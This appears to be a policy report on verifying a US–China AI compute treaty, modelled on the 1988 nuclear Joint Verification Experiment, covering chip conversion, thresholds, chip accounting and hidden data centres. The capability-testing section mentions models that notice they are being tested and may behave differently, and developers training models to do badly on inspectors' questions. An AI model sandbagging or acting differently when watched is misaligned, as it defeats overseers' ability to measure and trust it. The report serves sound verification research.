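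American officials also exaggerated what the random error allowed. Yield estimates at the time had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning that for a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore be as large as 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test would have less than a one-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. A country that cheated would run an equal risk of its test being measured at more than 600.

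Combining independent measurements reduces this kind of scatter. If each of Z methods is uncertain by a factor of K, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of K to the power 1/√Z. When each method is uncertain by a factor of 2, combining two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Averaging does not reduce a conversion error that all the readings share. Analysts can remove that error only by measuring an explosion of known size at the site itself.

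### What the 1988 experiment settled

In the Joint Verification Experiment, both sides measured the same two nuclear tests, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and that both teams took the measurements on site in August and September 1988.

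The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The distance between the bomb and the cable must be known precisely, because a one-metre error changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

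In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140, the same figure that the Soviet news agency TASS gave as the planned yield. The chief American negotiator said that the test had clearly stayed below the threshold. He was probably right, because the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error of 30%. But Washington had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

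The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) entered into force in December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), its final rules provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and seismic measurement of tests above 50 kilotons.

It is hard to say how much of this the experiment achieved. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations called the seismic data inadequate because they opposed further limits on testing, not because measurement was the real obstacle. In their account, the administrations also turned down a plan for twelve American stations inside the Soviet Union that would have improved the data. CORRTEX suited opponents of a complete ban too, because it works only when the testing country lets the other side drill beside the bomb. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical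 team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The experiment could end the technical dispute in 1988 partly because both governments by then wanted to end it.

### From operations to H100-equivalents

In AI, the counterpart of an explosion's yield is the number of operations in a training run. The counterpart of the seismic signal is whatever an inspector can observe, such as the number of chips, their electricity use and how long they run.

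Anyone who knows a language model's design and the amount of training data can calculate the operations used to train it without knowing the chip. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, training takes about two operations per weight to produce the output and four more to work out how to adjust it. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

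The problem is that the developer supplies both numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union's AI law, the American reporting order that President Trump revoked in 2025 and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on company-reported figures, without an independent technical check.

The amount of work done by one operation also depends on the number format. Chips store numbers in formats of a set length, usually 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Halving the length roughly doubles the operations per second on a chip built for the shorter format. A limit of 10²⁴ operations therefore allows more training for a developer who can use 16-bit numbers than for one who needs more operations at lower precision to get the same result. A treaty that did not name the format would invite a dispute about it.

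Total processing performance, the measure in the American rule on remote access, multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Huawei gave a figure of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations when it announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025, so that chip scores 8,000. By this measure, an Ascend 950 equals about 0.5 H100s, in line with Epoch AI's rating.

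A company that runs its models in 4-bit numbers could also fairly count one Ascend 950 as one H100. Huawei rates the chip at 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 handles no faster than 8-bit ones. Total processing performance doesn't reflect the Ascend's higher speed on 4-bit numbers, because 2,000 × 4 is also 8,000.

### Why equal ratings give unequal results

The makers' announced peak figures show how widely memory speed varies between chips with the same rating:

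| Chip | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight the model uses. For a model that uses all of its 100 billion 8-bit weights, that is 100 gigabytes per token. The 950PR can read them at most 16 times a second and the 950DT 40 times. The gap narrows when a chip serves many users at once, because each pass through the weights then produces a token for each user and arithmetic speed matters more.

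Training speed also depends on the network between chips. Thousands of chips each work on part of the job and have to exchange results after every step, so a slow connection delays them all. Software that schedules the work badly adds further delays. Engineers summarise these losses as utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose an H100 cluster reached 40% utilisation and an Ascend cluster 25% (both figures are invented). An Ascend chip with half the rated peak speed of an H100 would then do only about 31% as much work.

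An inspector who had only the electricity bill could overestimate China's compute, as the American analysts did. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware draws about 10 megawatts. If Huawei's chips needed twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's, an inspector using that ratio would credit a 20-megawatt Huawei site with 20,000 H100-equivalents when it held only 10,000. China would then be accused of having twice the compute it had declared.

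Counting operations inside the chip would avoid the conversion. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic, but according to Ansari they exist for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's low-level software can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Each side would also have to trust the other's meters, so for the next few years an agreement would probably depend on conversion factors.

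### The thresholds in the main proposals

Researchers who want a treaty have suggested limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four are Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed system for pausing AI worldwide, Scher and colleagues' draft international agreement against the early creation of superintelligence, Miotti and colleagues' policy plan, and Anthony Aguirre's book-length argument. In the table, "regulated" means that an activity needs a licence or monitoring.

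| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Hardware regulated above | Hardware prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

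Scher and colleagues would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because a developer could otherwise start from a finished model and stay under the main limit.

The hardware limits are inexact. Aguirre's limit of 10¹⁸ operations per second is the peak speed of about 500 H100s on 8-bit numbers but about 1,000 on 16-bit numbers. The limit of 16 H100s is defined in terms of one chip, so a Chinese operator would need a conversion factor to apply it. The limit would be 32 Ascend 950s if each counts as 0.5 H100s, but 50 if each counts as 0.32. Even 50 would make a very small facility. The American rule on remote access, by comparison, starts at about 750 H100s.

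A limit on hardware helps enforce a limit on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to complete a large training run. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. An operator who stayed below the hardware limit could therefore evade Scher and colleagues' monitoring rule quite easily, but could hardly complete a prohibited run.

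Existing law is milder. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The revoked American order also required companies to report large clusters, defined as those with both a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. This definition is a useful precedent for a treaty because it included networking speed, which H100-equivalents leave out.

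A threshold's purpose determines whether it should rise or fall over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise about tenfold every 20 months. Ansari notes a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for a similar reason. A threshold meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

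### How better algorithms overtake a fixed number

The compute needed for a given level of performance keeps dropping because developers improve model structure, choose better training data and waste fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year.

A treaty's compute limit would remain effective for much longer at the low end of this range than at the high end. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁴. The dangerous run would fit under the limit after a little over four years at threefold progress a year, but after less than 14 months at sixtyfold progress. Progress would close the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest prohibitions in the table in about six years at the slow rate and 20 months at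 the fast one.

The parties could agree to lower the threshold each year, but they would have to agree on the rate. If the limit began at 10²⁵, the low estimate would set the next year's limit at 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the high one at 1.7 × 10²³. These limits differ about twentyfold after one year, whereas the error at Semipalatinsk was threefold. A government could choose the high estimate out of caution, much as the Air Force's panel chose a low correction, but its rival would suspect a more selfish motive. European law allows regulators to change their threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

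Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models in other ways. Barnett describes distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run over many small clusters, each below the limit. Models can also give better answers when they run for longer, so a model trained below the limit might become dangerous if it uses a lot of compute at inference. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, using much less compute than the stronger model needed.

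Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also need to restrict some AI research. This follows if progress is anywhere near the top of the range, but restricting research would make verification far harder, since a research result can be a page of mathematics. A falling limit would also force inspectors to look for ever smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before any other part of a compute agreement.

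A common compute threshold would not give the two programmes equal capability. If one side's methods were three times as efficient, its models at the threshold would match a rival's models trained with three times as much compute. Even a perfect conversion between Nvidia and Huawei chips would not remove that advantage.

### Testing what a model can do

A treaty could limit capabilities directly, without converting chips to a common scale, if both sides accepted the tests. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and these institutes have tried to produce common results. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported on a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the way engineers had optimised the model to run. Optimisation often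 means storing the weights in a shorter number format, so the same model might well score differently on two countries' hardware.

A later exercise tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes found that people still had to check the software's grading of the answers. An American test in English and a Chinese test in Mandarin could therefore produce different results for the same model even if both sides acted in good faith. China took part in neither exercise, so the only experience of joint testing comes from governments that largely trust one another.

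The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. Given ten independent attempts, the model has a 40% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to break into a computer network can keep trying unless the network's defenders block them, so the 40% figure may be closer to the real danger. Instructions and tools matter too, because a model that can run code and search the web may complete tasks it could not complete by writing text alone. To compare scores, the two sides would have to use the same language, instructions, tools, number of attempts and compute per attempt.

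Even then the score might not represent ordinary use. Some models have written, in their reasoning before an answer, that a task looks like a test. If such a model then behaves differently, its score reflects only how it behaves when tested. A developer could also train a model to do badly on questions the developer expects inspectors to ask. An explosion's yield, by contrast, does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it. A high score is good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it does not, and a party that wants to prove compliance needs the low score to be convincing.

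The two sides also start with unequal access. The American institute has tested DeepSeek's published models on its own, but Beijing cannot do the same with the secret weights of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, as one way round this. One party supplies a secret model and the other supplies secret test questions. A program that both have read runs the test, and neither learns anything except the result. The board warns that some states could probably break this protection. The method would also need a chip that both parties trusted, which is again difficult because the two programmes use different stacks.

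Capability tests are better for deciding which models deserve attention than for proving that a country has no model above a limit. Compute is a worse guide to danger, but the chips and electricity used in a very large training run are harder to hide than a model's abilities.

### An AI version of the 1988 experiment

Washington and Beijing could calibrate their chips by running one agreed job on each stack while both sides measured it, much as the nuclear laboratories calibrated their test sites. No government appears to have proposed exactly this, but the steps involved are ordinary. The job could be training a small model from published code on published data, so that neither side would reveal its methods or model weights.

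Training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of text would take 1.2 × 10²² operations. With the utilisation figures invented above, and assuming the Ascend's peak 16-bit speed is half the H100's, 1,000 H100s would finish in 8.4 hours and 1,000 Ascend 950s in 26.7, which gives a conversion factor of 0.32. If the teams also recorded electricity use and network traffic, inspectors would learn how to estimate an Ascend site's computation from outside. American seismologists lacked the equivalent correction until 1988. The two finished models should perform almost identically. If they did not, the number formats or the software would be affecting the results in a way that the operation count does not capture.

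One job would not be enough, because inference depends more on memory than training does and so needs its own conversion factor. Each new generation of chips needs one too. Huawei's engineers are also still improving their code, so a factor measured in January could be badly out of date by December. The seismologists did not have this problem, since the rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one year to the next.

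Each side would also have a reason to make its own chip run slowly in the tests. Suppose a treaty capped a site at 10,000 H100-equivalents and an Ascend 950 was measured at 0.32 of an H100. China could install 31,250 of them. If its engineers had deliberately used slow code in the tests, and each chip could really do half an H100's work, the site would have the capacity of 15,625 H100s, 56% over the cap. The United States would be tempted to run the H100 slowly, so that each Ascend chip counted for more against China's allowance.

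Letting the visiting team try to speed up the host's code would expose the crudest tricks, though the hosts would know their own chips much better. The parties could instead set each factor by the best performance anyone had demonstrated, including in commercial use, and revise it whenever a better result appeared. This would put whichever side published its results at a disadvantage, and companies might stop publishing them.

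The history of the test ban suggests running the experiment before there is a treaty to ratify. In 1974 the negotiators made the exchange of calibration data depend on ratification, and neither happened for more than a decade. A calibration run does not commit anyone to a limit, so a government that opposes limits can still agree to it, and the results would be ready if its successor wanted them. Opponents could demand another measurement after every result, as van der Vink and Paine say happened in the 1980s. The parties could make that harder by agreeing beforehand how much error they would accept.

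Location need not be a serious obstacle. For the most sensitive work, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. A calibration run using public code could take place at ordinary commercial sites, one in each country. Nvidia's chips could stay in America and Huawei's in China, just as the visiting teams in 1988 brought measuring equipment but not their bombs.

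## How could undeclared computing capacity be found?

A conversion factor between Nvidia and Huawei chips helps only with chips that inspectors know about, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave some undeclared. To find these, inspectors can count every chip at the factory and follow it to a declared facility, so that a diverted chip leaves a gap in the accounts. They can also search for the buildings where undeclared chips are running.

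Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on counting chips. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI processors, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips. Searching buildings would take inspectors into many places that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run governments' classified networks. They want states to track AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. But a stolen chip may be harder to recover than stolen plutonium, because it gives off no radiation and looks from a distance like any other computer part.

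### Counting at the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies outside China make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip from fabrication to installation, and if this record-keeping failed, governments could halt production.

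All five companies belong to the American-led chain. SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines and CXMT has begun to make high-bandwidth memory, so even a perfect audit of all five would soon reveal little about Huawei's output. The Chinese chain is also narrow, and inspectors could count there just as well if Beijing let them in. But it may widen, and each new supplier would add a plant to inspect. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee on China, describes a drive to bring nearly every major segment of the supply chain inside the country.

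Beijing could order SMIC and CXMT to admit inspectors. Washington has less power over TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, and Taiwan's government would find it very hard to admit Chinese inspectors, since Beijing claims the island. An international body might be able to carry out inspections there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades without treating Taiwan as a state.

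Inside the factory, the difficulty is verifying the yield, which is the share of processors that work. A chip factory prints many processors on each disc of silicon, called a wafer, and throws away those that fail testing. Suppose a factory processes enough wafers for 3 million processors and reports a yield of 40%. Inspectors would expect 1.2 million working chips. If the true yield were 50%, another 300,000 could leave without appearing in the accounts. Inspectors would therefore need to know the number of wafers, see the test results and count the rejected processors before the factory destroys them. They would also have to distinguish AI processors from the phone processors that SMIC makes on the same lines.

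Chip makers keep their yields secret, and SMIC's are politically sensitive because they show how well American export controls are working. An information barrier could let inspectors check production without learning the yields. Sealed counters could compare the number of wafers with the working chips and scrap made from them, and show the inspector only whether the totals match.

Inspectors could also check chip production against memory supply. Each chip model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so the output of the memory plants limits how many chips a company can finish. This works well for Nvidia but much less well for Huawei's 950PR, which probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would have to count that chip at the packaging plant.

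### Checking the starting stock

A factory count covers only new chips, which Barnett expects to be considerably easier to track than the millions that companies have already bought. He also warns that governments expecting a treaty may stockpile chips beforehand. Each side would begin by declaring what it has, and the other would want to check the declaration.

Nuclear inspectors do this with a balance, which carries over to chips with little change:

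expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap

They then count what is there, and any shortfall is "material unaccounted for". The opening stock is hard to establish because it depends on events before the inspectors arrived. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, the IAEA went back through the operating records of its enrichment plant to see whether the declared uranium matched what the plant could have produced. TSMC and SMIC hold the equivalent records for chips, and Nvidia and Huawei hold sales records that show where the chips went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors also use the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment, since a hidden site would need that equipment as well as chips.

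Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% can lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Finished chips are separate items with serial numbers, so a careful count need not have any measurement error.

Nobody outside the companies has done such a count. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which works from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That number matches Epoch's total in H100-equivalents, so it probably measures computing power rather than physical chips. Of the total, 15.7 million have an identifiable owner. Epoch assigns another 1.1 million to China as a whole,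 and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller and unknown owners. Many of these owners are probably legitimate, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists ordinary businesses, research laboratories and government-backed projects among the buyers outside the big cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unexplained, which gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

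Inspectors can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for large ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier list of more than 500 systems, which its compilers estimated was 10% to 20% of the total.

The accounts would have to become much more accurate to rule out a hidden cluster. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that a mistake in its treatment of the cloud company Oracle had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). That was almost as much as it then attributed to all of China. To exclude a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents in a total of 20 million, the accounts must be accurate to within 0.5%, and to exclude 10,000, to within 0.05%. Inspectors with access to company records would do better than Epoch can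 with public ones, but their error would have to be ten times smaller than Epoch's 5% in the first case and a hundred times smaller in the second.

Some forecasters are optimistic about finding undeclared computing capacity. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to control AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records lead to the others. The remaining 1.5% of 20 million chips would still be 300,000. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes another project estimate, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. This 80% interval assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. The project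 adds that its team disagreed about secret programmes and remains very unsure.

Inspectors would also have to check that the declared chips are real. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips on site. They describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and look for tampering with the labels. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips.

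### Smuggled and rented chips

A smuggled chip leaves the country where its last legal owner bought it with one chip fewer than its records show, and China with one more than its import records explain. Barnett notes that anyone who relies on financial or supply-chain records may miss such chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excluded them and estimated that China had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips raises the Chinese stock from about 1.1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty is more troubling than the median, because Epoch's range is wide enough to include 130 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

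An amnesty for everything declared at the start would remove Beijing's main reason for leaving smuggled chips out of its first declaration, which is that declaring them could expose its smuggling routes. It would also let China keep the chips, which Congress might not forgive. But a first declaration that omitted a third of one side's compute would be of little use to either government.

Trade records alone will not reveal all undeclared computing capacity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose searching customs data for unusual chip movements, but note that a country can avoid this check by making its own chips. Documents can also be false. Nvidia's chips pass through a handful of large distributors and then many small resellers worldwide, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak against a sophisticated buyer.

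A treaty would also have to specify which country's total includes rented chips. A Chinese company may rent 50,000 H100s that belong to a Malaysian firm and never leave Malaysia. That compute is Chinese if the treaty counts chips by user, but not if it counts them by location. Inspectors searching for hidden sites need to know where chips are, while enforcing a limit on each programme's total also requires knowing who uses them. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer, which would provide that information. Malaysia would have to agree to both the inspections and the audits, so a treaty between the United States and China alone would not cover these chips.

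### What satellites and power records can show

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually requires rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

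Koopmanschap and Barten find that the clues disappear quickly as the site gets smaller:

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

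Researchers conclude that satellites can detect most sites above 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold is based on one study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, but the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than a public project can.

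A limit in megawatts also affects the two stacks differently. A site full of Huawei chips, which probably need more electricity per operation, reaches 10 megawatts with less computing power than a site full of Nvidia chips, so a Chinese official choosing which chips to hide would do better to hide smuggled Nvidia ones. The limit also weakens over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents in three years.

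Power records can reveal a data centre that overhead images don't identify. Most businesses use less electricity at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. But a steady demand of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 such mines. The United States alone has millions of customers with demand of around 0.1 megawatts. The method also requires honest records from the suspected country's utilities, and a government can keep a site's power use out of those records by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an output of tens of megawatts or more. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could put its data centre inside a power station.

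Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide even with deliberate concealment, but that hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 cannot be ruled out. They say this range is very uncertain. They also assume that each government controls its own chips properly, and do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other, which is the hardest part of the American–Chinese case.

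Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as an industrial site than to build it underwater, because technicians cannot easily repair machines on the seabed. Large clusters can fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

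### How long would a hidden site need?

The danger of a hidden site depends on how much computing it can do before anyone finds it. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, operations per second. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by this speed gives the run's length in seconds.

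| Hidden capacity (H100s) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times limit what periodic visits can achieve. Suppose the two governments need two weeks to confirm a violation and respond. To stop a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s, inspectors would have to visit at least every 15 days. No schedule of visits would stop a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same machines, because it would end before the governments could respond. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month, which is about as long as the 10²⁵ run would take. Large declared data centres would need monitoring equipment that stays on site and runs continuously, because one with 100,000 H100s could switch from permitted work to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and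 finish in three days.

Inspectors do not visit undeclared sites, so the time it takes to find them affects where to set the treaty's training threshold. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is also 10²⁶, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s breaches it only when the model is nearly finished. If the threshold is 10²⁴, the site breaches it after three days and still needs more than nine months to reach the dangerous level. Anyone who discovers the site during those months has found a clear violation and has time to act.

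Better algorithms reduce that margin. After one year of progress at the lowest rate Barnett cites, the dangerous run takes 97 days instead of 290, and at the highest rate it takes five days.

Chip accounting can reveal a violation earlier, because a violator needs time to divert, move and connect the chips before using them. If the two sides reconciled their factory and facility counts every month, they could discover that a batch of 10,000 chips was missing before anyone had installed it. The same chips might go unnoticed for months if the only check were satellite searches for their cooling towers.

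### Training spread over many small sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a violator that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, 5,000 in each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Satellites are not known to detect data centres that draw so little power. They suppose the split might add 30% to the cost, which a determined government could easily pay. If it added 30% to the time instead, the 20 sites would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 38 days.

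The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has studied a more extreme version. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote there limits unregistered clusters to 16 H100s, which would force a violator to use very small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges a loophole in the original draft. An evader could collect thousands of chips in clusters just under the limit, connect them over the internet, and deny wrongdoing if inspectors found one cluster.

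To close this gap, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes for each unregistered cluster, equal to the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and makes the evader use five times as many sites, or tens of thousands in all. The estimate may be much too high or too low because it comes from a simulator that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

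MIRI's explanation of the limit refers to high-bandwidth memory, but the draft treaty text says "accelerator memory". The difference matters for a treaty with China because the draft text would cover Huawei's 950PR, while a limit on high-bandwidth memory probably would not. An evader could then fill unregistered sites with the 950PR without the memory limit applying.

A network of this kind is also hard to keep secret, because it replaces one building with thousands of sites where something can go wrong. Satellites and power meters would probably miss every one of those sites. To stop the network, the parties would have to prevent the violator from getting 100,000 unrecorded chips, which again depends on chip accounting, or learn about it from someone who had worked on it.

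### Workers as a source of evidence

Undeclared data centres could be found through the people who work in them or supply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, lists researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment sellers among those who would know about a data centre. It proposes protection for whistleblowers, interviews by inspectors, and sting operations against people who trade in unregistered chips.

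The more people work at a site, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each of 200 people at a large site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With five people it is 5%. Real workers are less independent than this, since a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. A small site is safer from informers as well as from satellites, but a violator that needs thousands of small sites loses much of that advantage.

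Wasil and colleagues cite American financial regulation as a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million after a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016. This may not work as well between rival states. An engineer in either country who told foreigners about a classified data centre could go to prison, and a reward would do little to offset that risk. The treaty would have to make such reports lawful, and each government would have to believe that the other's workers knew they were lawful.

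Regular private interviews with randomly selected staff put less of the burden on workers, because an informer does not have to approach inspectors first or explain why he was seen at an embassy. The draft treaty gives interviews only a supporting role, mainly as spot checks on what each government reports. Interviews can lead inspectors to an undeclared building, but if no one mentions one, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

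### Military sites

Barnett notes that even an honest government cannot prove that military bases closed to inspectors contain no undeclared computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting any AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, but both countries' armed forces will want AI and will run some of it on their own machines.

Chip accounting gives a partial answer, because inspectors can count the chips that go into a closed site without entering it. If they know how many chips the factories made and how many are in the sites they can visit, the difference is the number in closed sites plus any that are missing. Similarly, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, if it tells the agency how much it has withdrawn.

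Each government would then have to assume the worst about the other's closed sites. If the treaty allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents on military bases, the other government would have to assume they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP every 29 days, or one of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year. With a limit of 1,000, those runs would take 290 days and eight years, but that limit might be too low for either military to accept.

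## How can inspectors check what declared chips are doing?

The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a prohibited model, so an inspector who has counted the chips in a declared data centre still does not know which they are doing. Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an operator declares a site with 10,000 H100s that only runs existing models. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days (10,000 chips × 720 hours), and a run at the limit would take about 700,000 of them at 40% utilisation. To rule out such a run, inspectors must account for more than 90% of the chip time. They must also add up the unexplained time across months, since an operator could spread one run over several.

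### What the inspectors record

The first visit needs no new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, inspectors could count the chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately.

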